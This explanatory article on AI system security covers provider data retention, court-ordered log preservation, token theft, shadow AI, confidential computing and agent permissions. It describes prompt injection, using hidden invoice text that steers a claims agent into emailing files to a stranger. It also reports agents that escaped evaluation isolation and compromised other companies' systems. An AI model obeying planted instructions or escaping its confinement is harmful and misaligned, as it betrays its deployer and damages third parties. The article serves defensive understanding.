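# Securing AI systems: use inside organisations, personal data in training, and autonomous agents

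## AI systems as targets: three security problems

AI system security is the part of computer security that covers systems built around a machine-learning model. Attackers can target such a system, it can leak what people give it, and it can do damage with the access it holds, sometimes with no attacker involved. Much of the subject is ordinary computer security, since these systems run on ordinary servers and networks, but the model itself is unusual. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI behaviour as tending to be more opaque and harder to predict than that of other computer systems. It adds that some weaknesses are difficult to mitigate because they are inherent to the model or its training data.

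### The parts of an AI system

A model is a trained network that produces text or actions from its input. Today it is usually a large language model, which works on text. Developers train a model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts that text well. This first stage, called pre-training, draws heavily on the internet. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it more briefly on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Answering is a separate stage, when the parameters stay fixed and the model computes a response from the text it receives.

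That text sits in the context window, which holds everything a model reads at once: instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and results from other software. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares it to a working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. A customer's letter in the context window does not alter the model, and the model can no longer access the letter after the conversation ends unless other software has stored it. But the provider, the company that runs the model as a service, may well keep a copy, a practice usually called retention. If the provider later trains on that copy, the letter can influence the next model.

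In retrieval, software searches a store of documents and places the matches in the context window before the model answers, so the model can work from a contract or a price list that was never in its training data. A tool is a function the model can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. The model only writes a request; other software runs the function and puts the result into the context window.

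A connector is software that links a model to another system's data or functions. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a server offer "resources" (data for the model to use) and "tools" (functions for it to execute). One connector can therefore let a model both read data and take actions, and a person who installs it only for reading may also enable the actions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) claims that MCP is the industry standard for connecting agents to applications and that its development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

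An agent is a model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out through connected tools. It works in a loop, requesting an action, reading the result, and then requesting the next one. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for evidence, describes agents as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. It notes that organisations can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight.

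### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to handle household and motor claims. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their policies, drafts letters and can approve small payments. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system for its own staff or customers. A provider owns the model and runs it on its own machines.

A customer emails her insurer to say that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen floor, and she attaches the plumber's invoice. The context window of the insurer's AI assistant now holds the insurer's standing instructions, her email and the invoice. The model requests a search of the policy store, and retrieval adds the clause on water damage to the context. The model drafts a letter accepting the claim. Because the invoice is below the insurer's limit, the model then calls the payment tool, and the insurer's payment system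 sends the money.

This is an ordinary use of AI, but it sends the customer's email, her policy and the plumber's invoice to another company's servers. It also puts text written by two outsiders, the customer and the plumber, in the same context window as the insurer's own instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. This division of labour complicates security further because the insurer cannot inspect how the provider trained the model, and the provider does not decide which files the assistant may open.

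### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

People also use "AI security" to mean using AI to attack or defend ordinary software. An intruder may use a model to search a web server for flaws, and a security team may use one to sort through its alerts. Megas and colleagues separate these subjects under three headings. "Thwart" covers resistance to attackers who use AI, "Defend" covers defenders' use of AI, and "Secure" covers the protection of AI systems themselves, including their supply chains and the data they rely on. The claims assistant belongs under "Secure", where the examples include insurers using AI to set premiums and companies using it to summarise or draft email.

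The headings overlap, so a case that fits under two of them is a fair test of whether the distinction is useful. For example, a programmer's agent that can run commands might read a bug report in which an attacker has hidden instructions, follow them, and break into another company's server through an unpatched login page.

There were two separate failures here. The agent acted for someone other than its user, which is a security failure of an AI system. The login page also had a vulnerability, an ordinary software flaw that a human intruder could have exploited in the same way. The server's owner needs to repair the page regardless of who or what exploited it, but the repair won't stop the programmer's agent from following the next hidden instruction.

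If a criminal instead set his own agent on the same server, the commands could be identical, and the server's owner might see no difference in the logs. But this agent would be doing what its user asked. No AI system would have failed its user or deployer, so the case belongs wholly to AI as a means of attack. NIST draws the same boundary in its request, which covers the hijacking of agents but not their misuse to carry out cyberattacks. The distinction depends on whether the AI system stayed within what its user, its deployer and the owners of the systems it was given had permitted, not on the technical content of the attack.

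That test also applies to a case in which no outsider had planted an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper cites it as an example of agents exploiting the systems meant to confine them. Under the test, the escape from confinement is a failure of the AI system, while the break-in at Hugging Face is an ordinary intrusion.

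Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its developer's restrictions, for instance to obtain instructions for malware. Vassilev and colleagues count this as an attack on the AI system, which they call "misuse enablement", because the user has defeated a restriction that the system's owner put there. That seems right for the act of defeating the restriction, but what the user then does with the malware is a separate subject.

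### Three problems on the AI side of the line

Security failures of AI systems include three problems that people tend to treat as one. The problems differ in what is at risk, who could cause the harm and when it occurs.

| | Data and permissions inside an organisation | User data entering training | Actions an agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Confidential files, customer records, and the access rights the assistant holds | People's control over their own data, and its secrecy if a model reproduces it | Money, records, and systems that may belong to third parties |
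| Who could cause the harm | Curious or careless staff, an outside attacker, the provider, or whoever set the permissions | The developer, by its own decision; later, anyone who can question the finished model | An attacker, a user who asks for too much, or nobody in particular |
| When it occurs | While the assistant answers, and for as long as anyone retains the text | At training, perhaps months after the conversation, with effects that last as long as the model is in use | At the moment the action runs |

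The first problem can arise without malice. A clerk in the motor department asks the claims assistant whether a colleague who holds a policy with the company has made any claims. The clerk could not open that file in the records system, but the assistant searches the whole document store, so it finds the colleague's medical report and summarises it. The assistant worked as the insurer had set it up, and the mistake was in the permissions. Whatever the assistant reads also goes to the provider, where the insurer's own access rules no longer apply.

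User data in training is an unusual security problem because the harm can begin with a business decision instead of a breach. Suppose the provider's terms allow it to train on conversations, and the insurer's lawyers missed the clause. A year later, a stranger using the provider's newer model types a claimant's name and the village where she had her accident, and the model adds the details of her injury. This can happen through memorisation, in which a model stores particular training text. Even if the insurer has deleted its own copy by then, the details remain in the model.

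In the third problem, the assistant does something that nobody with authority allowed. The plumber's invoice might contain white text on a white background telling the assistant to send the complete claim file to an outside address. If the assistant does so, this is a prompt injection, an attack in which text makes a model follow an attacker's wishes instead of those of its user or deployer. The assistant can also act without authority when there is no attacker, for example by paying twice because the customer sent her invoice again with a reminder. NIST's request for information covers both cases. It lists attacks on the model during training or use, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat, for example because they satisfy the letter of an objective but miss its purpose.

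The security requirements in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise apply whether a prohibited action results from manipulation, model error or objectives that differ from the user's. The paper does not count an action as a security violation if it is blocked before it runs. By this definition, an assistant that requests a forbidden payment and is blocked may have failed at its task, but it has not breached the insurer's security.

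The first and third problems overlap, and definitions draw the line between them in slightly different places. NIST limits its request to systems whose actions can make persistent changes outside themselves, and it excludes chatbots and retrieval systems that do not act autonomously. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also counts opening a file as an action. If the assistant could only search and answer, the clerk's question about a colleague would fall outside NIST's scope but within the paper's. Such cases can be sorted by which permission was wrong. The fault is of the first kind if the assistant could read something it should not have had access to, and of the third if it had legitimate access but then did something with the material that no one had approved. Both faults may occur in a single incident, such as an email sent with the wrong attachment.

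### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally groups harms by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people learn the information, integrity means that data and behaviour stay as they should be, and availability means that people can use the system when they need it. For the claims assistant, the leaked medical report is a loss of confidentiality and the double payment is a loss of integrity. A flood of enormous attachments that delayed genuine claims would be a loss of availability. One fault can damage more than one of these properties, and guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies outlines a scenario in which all three fail together in a chain of agents.

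The match is not perfect, though. Vassilev and colleagues define each loss by what an attacker seeks to do, and their catalogue excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary. By their definitions, the double payment is not an integrity violation because nobody set out to cause it, whereas NIST's later request would include it. The use of user data in training fits even less well. An outsider can damage a model's integrity by planting text in the training data. But if a provider trains on a claimant's letters under terms that the insurer accepted, it is possible that no unauthorised person ever sees them and all three properties remain intact. She may still object to the use of her letters to improve a product, because she wrote them to get her floor repaired.

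### Why one remedy leaves the other problems standing

The insurer's lawyers find the training clause and negotiate a contract that bars the provider from training on anything the assistant sends. The following week, the invoice with instructions hidden in white type arrives, and the assistant emails the claim file to a stranger through the insurer's own mail system. The provider has kept to the contract, which covers only what the provider does with text it receives and so did not prevent this leak.

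Restricting the assistant also leaves some problems unsolved. If the insurer limits the assistant's access to the claim being handled, the clerk can no longer use it to read about a colleague, and a hijacker has less to steal. But the assistant can still pay that claim twice, and without the contract the provider could still train on it. If the insurer instead removes the payment and email tools, the assistant cannot pay or send anything, but it still answers the clerk's questions from the whole document store, and every answer still passes through the provider's servers.

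In a real insurer, lawyers would probably sign the contract, IT staff would set the permissions, and claims managers would decide what the assistant may approve. Each group could truthfully report that its own part was secure, even if the assistant as a whole was not.

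## Confidential data sent to AI services

Suppose a claims handler at the insurer gives the assistant a customer's medical report and asks for a summary. The report can stay on other companies' machines for a month, and sometimes for years. In *Position*, a survey of privacy risks in language models, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) classify leaks of a provider's stored chats as incidents that do not directly involve the model. The risk depends on who runs the servers, who may read the logs and what the contract allows.

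### The route of one prompt

The assistant might reach OpenAI's models through the company's API, the interface that lets one firm's software send requests to another's. OpenAI documents in some detail how it handles these requests.

Before the assistant sends the report, anyone who can see the handler's screen or access copies made by the insurer's own software can read it. The assistant sends it under TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, so someone intercepting the traffic learns little more than that the insurer is contacting OpenAI. That protection ends at the machine that decrypts the traffic, which may not belong to the provider. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests to its American and European regional addresses inside the region. An intruder at Cloudflare might therefore read the report without touching OpenAI's servers.

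A language model normally needs readable text, so the report next sits unencrypted in the memory of the computers that run the model. An administrator with enough privileges could read it there, as could an attacker who had stolen that administrator's credentials. The location of those computers affects which countries' courts have jurisdiction over them. A British insurer can have OpenAI store its data in the United Kingdom, but OpenAI does not offer processing there, so the report may still pass through machines abroad. The servers may also cache the intermediate numbers that the model computed from the report, to avoid recomputing them if the next request begins with the same text. OpenAI encrypts this cache and discards it within 24 hours.

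Other copies last longer. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but it records prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs. By default it keeps these for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. It also keeps "application state", the data that a feature needs to work. For example, it keeps an uploaded file or a saved conversation until the customer deletes it. If a developer at the insurer uploads the medical report as a file instead of putting its text in the request, that copy has no set deletion date, and a breach a year later could expose it.

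The provider keeps the logs so that it can look for misuse. Software does most of this work, but people may read what it flags. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to the company's most capable models, no employee can read a retained conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Eligible customers can ask for these records, while the rest have to trust the company. The software can also flag conversations wrongly. For example, it might mistake a claim about a poisoning for a request for help with one, and a reviewer would then read the medical report.

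Deletion also has exceptions. Mireshghallah and Li found that Anthropic's terms, as of September 2025, allowed the company to keep a flagged prompt for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The provider can delete only its own copies. If the assistant has sent part of the report to an outside MCP server, that server's operator decides how long to keep it.

### New York Times v. OpenAI

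A court can also stop a provider from deleting users' chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles. Other publishers joined in, and they sought ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused their request that OpenAI preserve every log, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had told it to delete. Four months later she still had no clear answer, and on 13 May she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

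The order covered only some types of customer account, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

| Account | OpenAI's usual practice at the time | Under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Removes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Removes deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Lets the organisation's administrators set the period | No |
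| API, standard terms | Removes prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero retention | Does not store prompts or answers | No |

The preservation order covered Team, even though it was a paid plan for workplaces. The court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded Enterprise customers, but OpenAI did hold their data, so another court could decide differently. Zero-retention customers were better protected because OpenAI had no text of theirs to preserve.

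The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October with both sides' agreement, ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to more than 80 web domains that the publishers had named. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 could therefore remain stored after the order ended. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can access the stored data.

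Preserving a log is a separate legal step from handing it over, and in October 2025 OpenAI said it was not giving the held data to anyone at that time. But the publishers did obtain other orders for logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that on 5 January a district judge upheld the handover of 20 million anonymised conversations. In March, Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Anonymising a conversation takes more than removing the account holder's name, because the details in a medical report can be enough to identify its subject.

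The parties have kept fighting over the logs. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence, which the company denied (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). OpenAI formally replied in August, denying that it had violated a preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). At the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

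### The theft of the Drift tokens

Customer data can also leak through a smaller supplier that has access to it. Software often connects to another company's system with an OAuth token, a string of characters used in place of a password. Anyone who holds the token generally has the access it grants.

Drift, made by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, from at least 8 to 18 August 2025 intruders used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from those businesses' Salesforce accounts. CyberScoop quotes a Google analyst, Austin Larsen, as saying that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The number of confirmed victims may be lower.

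The intruders also sought further credentials, including access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, according to *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025). *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (Decipher, 2025) reports that the campaign spread to Drift's other integrations, after which Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

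The tokens were ordinary credentials, so nobody had to trick Drift's model, and a thief could have used them in the same way if the product had contained no AI. AI assistants add to the problem because they are more useful when they can reach more systems, which gives companies a reason to grant them wide and lasting access. The insurer's contract with its model provider would not have helped. Short-lived tokens and narrower permissions would limit such a theft, as would an up-to-date list of connected products, which would let someone revoke the right token quickly.

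### Shadow AI and weak contracts

Shadow AI is the use of AI for work through a service or account that the organisation has not approved. A claims handler at an insurer uses shadow AI if she finds her employer's assistant slow and pastes a medical report into her own ChatGPT account to get a summary, even if she pays for the account and the summary is excellent. Mireshghallah and Li list an early case from 2023, in which Samsung employees leaked proprietary data through ChatGPT.

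Approved use under a weak contract is a different problem. If the insurer's managers chose the assistant and overlooked a clause that lets the provider keep everything for years, the handler has done nothing wrong. The insurer can fix this by renegotiating the contract, but the new terms won't cover data that staff enter through personal accounts.

Some cases are less clear. Using an approved service through a personal login counts as shadow AI, because the approval covered the company's account and its terms. A supplier may also add an AI feature to a program that the insurer bought years ago. The staff are then using approved software, but nobody at the insurer agreed to send text to a model provider. It makes most sense to treat this as a procurement failure, since the staff could hardly have known.

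Estimates of how common shadow AI is depend heavily on the method. Surveys capture only what people admit to, and "have you used AI at work without approval?" is a much broader question than "have you pasted customer data into a personal account?". Network monitoring doesn't rely on honesty, but it misses employees' own phones, and a count of visits to a chatbot site doesn't show what they typed. When a security vendor counts traffic among its own customers, it samples only firms worried enough to buy monitoring. A percentage is hard to interpret without the question, the sample and a definition of "unapproved".

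### Approved accounts, inspection and in-house models

The simplest control is to give staff an approved account that is good enough to use. The insurer can then choose the terms, set the retention period where the plan allows it, and close the account when someone leaves, none of which it can do with a personal account. The approved account still sends the medical report to the provider, so everything on the route described above still applies.

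Outbound inspection software on the laptop, in the browser or on the network examines text before it leaves and blocks or reports anything that matches a rule, such as a card number or a "confidential" label. It works best on data with a fixed format. It may miss a diagnosis that a handler retypes in her own words, or a photograph of the screen. Inspection on the network also has to decrypt traffic to read it, which creates another place where the insurer's secrets are readable.

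The insurer could instead run an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the parameters for others to use, on its own machines. No provider would then receive the data, so it couldn't be exposed by a provider's staff or logs, or by a court order addressed to a provider. The insurer would still have its own logs, which a court can also demand. Its IT department would have to protect the servers, which a large provider might do better. The insurer would also be limited to models it can download. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, is available only from Anthropic or through one of three cloud companies.

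Buying access to a model through a cloud company changes who holds the data. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the retained text stays with Amazon, and AWS's *Data retention* states that the service does not currently share content with model makers. But to use Fable 5 or 5.1 under the standard terms, customers have to choose a setting that permits review by Amazon.

### Zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider processes each request without keeping the prompt or the answer. In the New York Times case, this was the only arrangement that left nothing to preserve. However, OpenAI offers it only to customers it has approved, and still keeps data from stored conversations, uploaded files and batch jobs when the setting is on. It also retains images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for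 frontier models* (2026). The company reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on particular models from particular customers, with written notice.

In 2026 zero data retention came into conflict with providers' efforts to detect misuse. From 9 June, Anthropic required customers of its strongest models to accept 30 days' retention. It argued that providers can detect some attacks only by keeping requests and comparing them, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic wrote that it expected the decision to be unpopular and possibly bad for business. The decision did prove unpopular, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) names Microsoft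 among the companies that restricted internal use.

Both providers then proposed to continue monitoring while leaving the data under the customer's control. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August. Its automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls or is encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also stores the monitoring data in the customer's cloud. Willing's headline is overstated, however, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default in November 2026, with zero retention as a temporary option for eligible customers until the new system is ready.

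I think the argument for some monitoring across requests is sound, and the new designs answer the objection that the provider ends up with everyone's secrets. But the insurer would now hold a month or so of its prompts in its own cloud account, where an intruder could steal them and a court could order the insurer to hand them over. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that large US financial institutions wanted to know who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can access, and when a human may look. The answer about automated review is the hardest for a customer to check. Software can analyse a prompt only after a program has decrypted it, so the customer needs to know which program that is and what else it does.

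### Confidential computing

Confidential computing attempts to answer that question with hardware. The processor runs the provider's code in an isolated area and proves to the client which code is there before the client sends anything. This proof, called remote attestation, typically works as follows.

1. At the factory, the chip's maker gives the processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
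2. When the server starts, the processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts it, so that the machine's own administrators cannot read it. It loads the provider's code there and computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code at all.
3. The code inside creates a new pair of encryption keys and never lets the private key out.
4. The insurer's software sends a random number. The processor signs a statement that contains this number, the hash and the new public key.
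5. The insurer's software checks the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares the hash with those of the versions it has decided to accept.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the medical report with the public key and sends it. Only the code inside the protected area can decrypt it.

The random number stops a dishonest operator from replaying an old statement. Including the public key matters even more, because without it the operator could pass along a genuine statement from an honest server while the insurer encrypted its report to a key that the operator held. Large models also run mostly on graphics processors, which need a similar proof, or the text would leave the protected area partway through processing.

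Attestation establishes which code is running, but someone still has to check whether that code is safe. If the accepted version logs every prompt, attestation will still succeed. The insurer, or an auditor it trusts, has to be able to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the accepted hash. Each software update changes the hash, so the new version has to be checked too. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on these systems, lists updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. If a court ordered the provider to start logging prompts, the new code would have a different hash, and the insurer's software would refuse to connect unless the insurer had set it to accept updates automatically.

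*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, says that Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems, but that these fall short of end-to-end encryption because users still have to trust the hardware maker, the outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system. The developers of OpenPCC, an open standard for confidential AI services, write on the Cloud Security Alliance's site that timing, payments and metadata can also reveal who customers are, and they add a scheme to keep customers anonymous. Even with all these measures, the hardware no longer protects the report once an assistant sends it to an outside connector.

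### Whether to ban outside tools

Some organisations would rather ban outside AI tools altogether, because a provider cannot leak text it never receives and a ban is easier to explain than a list of exceptions. The usual objection is that staff will switch to personal accounts, which have worse terms and leave the employer unable to see what is sent.

OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its consumer plans, and the 2025 court order requiring it to preserve chats covered consumer accounts but not Enterprise ones. Under consumer terms introduced in September 2025, Anthropic keeps chats for five years unless the user opts out of training. Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 225,000 OpenAI credentials appeared on criminal markets and that public links exposed over 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. An employer can do little about stolen credentials or public links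 if the account belongs to an employee.

It is much harder to know how many people would move to personal accounts. Suppose a ban pushes a fraction *f* of the prompts from approved accounts to personal ones, stops the rest, and makes each displaced prompt *r* times as risky as before. The ban then increases the total risk only if *f* × *r* is greater than 1. If a fifth of the prompts move, personal accounts have to be more than five times as risky for the ban to increase the total risk. A survey taken after a ban can't measure *f*, because some of those employees were already using personal accounts. Estimating *f* would take measurements from before and after the ban in the same firms, including use on people's own phones. Microsoft's restriction doesn't help estimate *f* either, because it concerned particular models and left staff with others.

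Whether a ban makes sense also depends on what staff use now. If the insurer has no approved tool and its staff already use personal accounts, a ban doesn't take away a safer option, although it may push people onto devices that the insurer cannot monitor. If the insurer has a good approved account, banning all AI services removes that safer option while staff are still tempted to use personal accounts. I think a ban on using personal accounts for customer data makes sense when staff have an approved or in-house tool that does the job, but a ban on all AI services is hard to justify except for data that no outside company should ever hold.

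## What an assistant may read and do on a person's behalf

The assistant's accounts and keys for the insurer's other systems, not the contract with the provider, determine which of the insurer's files it can open and which payments it can make for a particular employee.

### Where an assistant gets its authority

The assistant can use the handler's login, for example by running on her laptop under her account or by controlling a browser in which she has already signed in. It can then open exactly what she can open. But other systems can't distinguish its actions from hers, so if the assistant pays a claim twice, both payments are logged under her name.

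The insurer can instead create a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The log then records the payment as the assistant's. But the same assistant works for every handler in the company, so its account needs access to everything any of them might ask about, which may include many folders that the clerk using it cannot open.

An assistant can also use a stored key, which is a long string of characters kept in a configuration file or an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to the programs it starts). Any program that can read the key can use it. The stolen Drift tokens were credentials of this general kind. An agent inherits credentials, network access and other privileges from the machine it runs on, often without anyone having decided that it should have them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls these inherited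 privileges "ambient authority".

### The confused deputy and least privilege

Authentication is the check on who is asking, and authorisation is the check on what that person or program may do. When the clerk in the motor department asked about a colleague's claims, authentication worked correctly for both him and the assistant. Authorisation failed because the document store checked whether the assistant was allowed to read the medical report, but nothing checked whether the clerk was.

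That made the assistant a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permission to carry out a request from someone who lacks that permission. The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988, after an incident with a compiler, a program that translates other programs. The compiler could write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. When one of them typed the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

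This can happen without malice, though an attacker can exploit the same weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access to almost everything on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider's do not.

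The usual remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. One violation the agencies describe is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

However, a program can satisfy least privilege and still be a confused deputy. Hardy's compiler needed to write to that directory, and the claims assistant needs to read every claim at some point in the week. The insurer therefore has to limit what the assistant can do for each request, as well as what its account can do in general.

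Identity and permission checks can both succeed for an action the user never wanted. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) considers an employee who has logged in and is allowed to send email, but whose assistant sends one to an attacker because of hidden text in a document.

### Retrieval with a permission check

Much of what the claims assistant reads comes from retrieval. Suppose the insurer's document store holds 2 million files, and a handler who can open 40,000 of them asks whether a policy covers burst pipes.

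1. Before anyone asks anything, indexing software opens every file through a service account and splits it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these in an index, along with the name of the file and a copy of its access list, which shows who may open it.
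3. The same model converts the handler's question into numbers, and the search finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
4. The software compares the access lists with the handler's identity and excludes passages from files that she can't open.
5. The remaining passages go into the context window, and the model writes an answer from them.

The permission check can also come before the search, so that the software only looks among the handler's 40,000 files. This gives better results. If the software searches everything and then discards what she can't open, the ten best matches may all be forbidden, and she gets no answer even though a useful passage was further down the list. She can open only 2% of the files, so if her permissions were unrelated to relevance, the search would have to fetch about 500 passages to leave her with ten. In practice it would need fewer, because motor handlers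 mostly ask about motor claims.

Either order keeps forbidden text away from the model, but filtering the finished answer is too late for that. By then the model has read the medical report, the provider's servers have received it, and an agent with tools may already have acted on it. Like outbound inspection, the filter can also miss a secret that the model has paraphrased. The clerk could learn a good deal about his colleague's health from "He probably shouldn't be driving before March", even though it contains no name, diagnosis or policy number. Filtering answers is still useful as a second check, for example to catch a password that someone left in a file that everyone can read.

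Checking before the search can fail too, because the index holds a copy of each access list. If a handler leaves the fraud team on Monday morning and the copies are not updated until that night, she can still read fraud files through the assistant all day. The agencies describe a similar failure in a customer-support agent that keeps relying on permission decisions from when it started up. The insurer can reduce the risk by having the software recheck permissions with the document store for the few passages it is about to use. A summary can also lose the restrictions on its source. If a manager has the assistant summarise a restricted report and saves the result in a shared folder, the index will treat the summary as an ordinary shared file.

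Microsoft's workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can search a company's emails and documents, and companies can set rules to keep it away from items with a confidentiality label. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot summarise labelled emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders despite those rules. According to Microsoft, nobody saw information that they weren't already authorised to see. The ordinary permissions had therefore worked, but the assistant had still processed text that employers had blocked it from using.

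### A salary file that anyone can open

Years ago, someone in the insurer's personnel department saved a spreadsheet of salaries in a folder that the whole company can read. Nobody noticed, because the file had a dull name and was six folders deep. When a handler asks the assistant what team leaders earn, it gives her the figures and a link to the spreadsheet.

Every check succeeded. The handler could have opened the file herself at any time, so the assistant was not a confused deputy. The folder's permissions were wrong, and the insurer should correct them. But the assistant did make the file easier to find. The file had been safe in practice because finding it took luck or a lot of patience, and retrieval removed that protection for every badly placed file at once. It is therefore also a mistake for an insurer to switch on company-wide search without first looking for exposed salaries,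 medical records and passwords. Before launch, it can search for them from an account with an ordinary employee's access, and leave whole areas such as personnel out of the index until someone has checked them.

The insurer's decision is harder when no single file contains the secret. Suppose one document gives a team's pay budget as £310,000, and another shows that five of its six members are on a grade that pays £50,000. The assistant can work out that the sixth, the team leader, earns £60,000. The handler is allowed to read both documents, and with some effort she could have done the subtraction herself. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user is authorised to see the result. File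 permissions can't settle this, because they apply to one file at a time.

### The intersection of three sets of rights

A sensible rule for each request is that the assistant may do only what the user may do, what the agent may do and what the task requires. In set notation, its effective authority is

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

where *U* is the set of the user's rights, *A* the agent's and *T* the task's needs. The symbol ∩ means that a right has to be in all three sets to count.

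For example, the handler can read 40,000 files, the assistant's service account can read 2 million, and a burst-pipe claim needs 12. If the service account alone determines access, she can reach all 2 million files through the assistant, 50 times as many as she can open herself. Limiting the assistant to files she can also read reduces the total to at most 40,000, and limiting it further to files the claim needs reduces it to at most 12. Anyone who hijacked the assistant while it worked on this claim could then steal only those 12 files.

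The assistant may get fewer than 12 files, because the task may need some that the handler isn't allowed to read. If one of the 12 is a fraud investigator's note that she has no access to, the assistant gets 11. It should then tell her that it can't complete the task, or pass the claim to someone with the right access. Fetching the note through the service account would be faster, but it would make the assistant a confused deputy again.

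The agent's own limit matters even when the user has wide rights. A senior manager may be allowed to delete claim records, but the insurer may not want any assistant to do that, whoever asks. The task's limit is harder to set. In the salary example, the task was to answer the handler's question, and that required the spreadsheet. If the assistant works out what a task requires from the request alone, this limit gives no protection against a user who asks for the wrong thing, so the insurer has to decide which kinds of task the assistant is for.

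Some tasks have no user. A customer's email might start the claims assistant at night, when no handler is working. Taken literally, the rule would then allow nothing. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, suggests giving such an agent its own identity and limit, as a department has. The insurer could also restrict a night-time task to the policy of the customer who wrote. It would then have to verify that the email came from her, since sender addresses are easy to forge.

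### Delegated credentials

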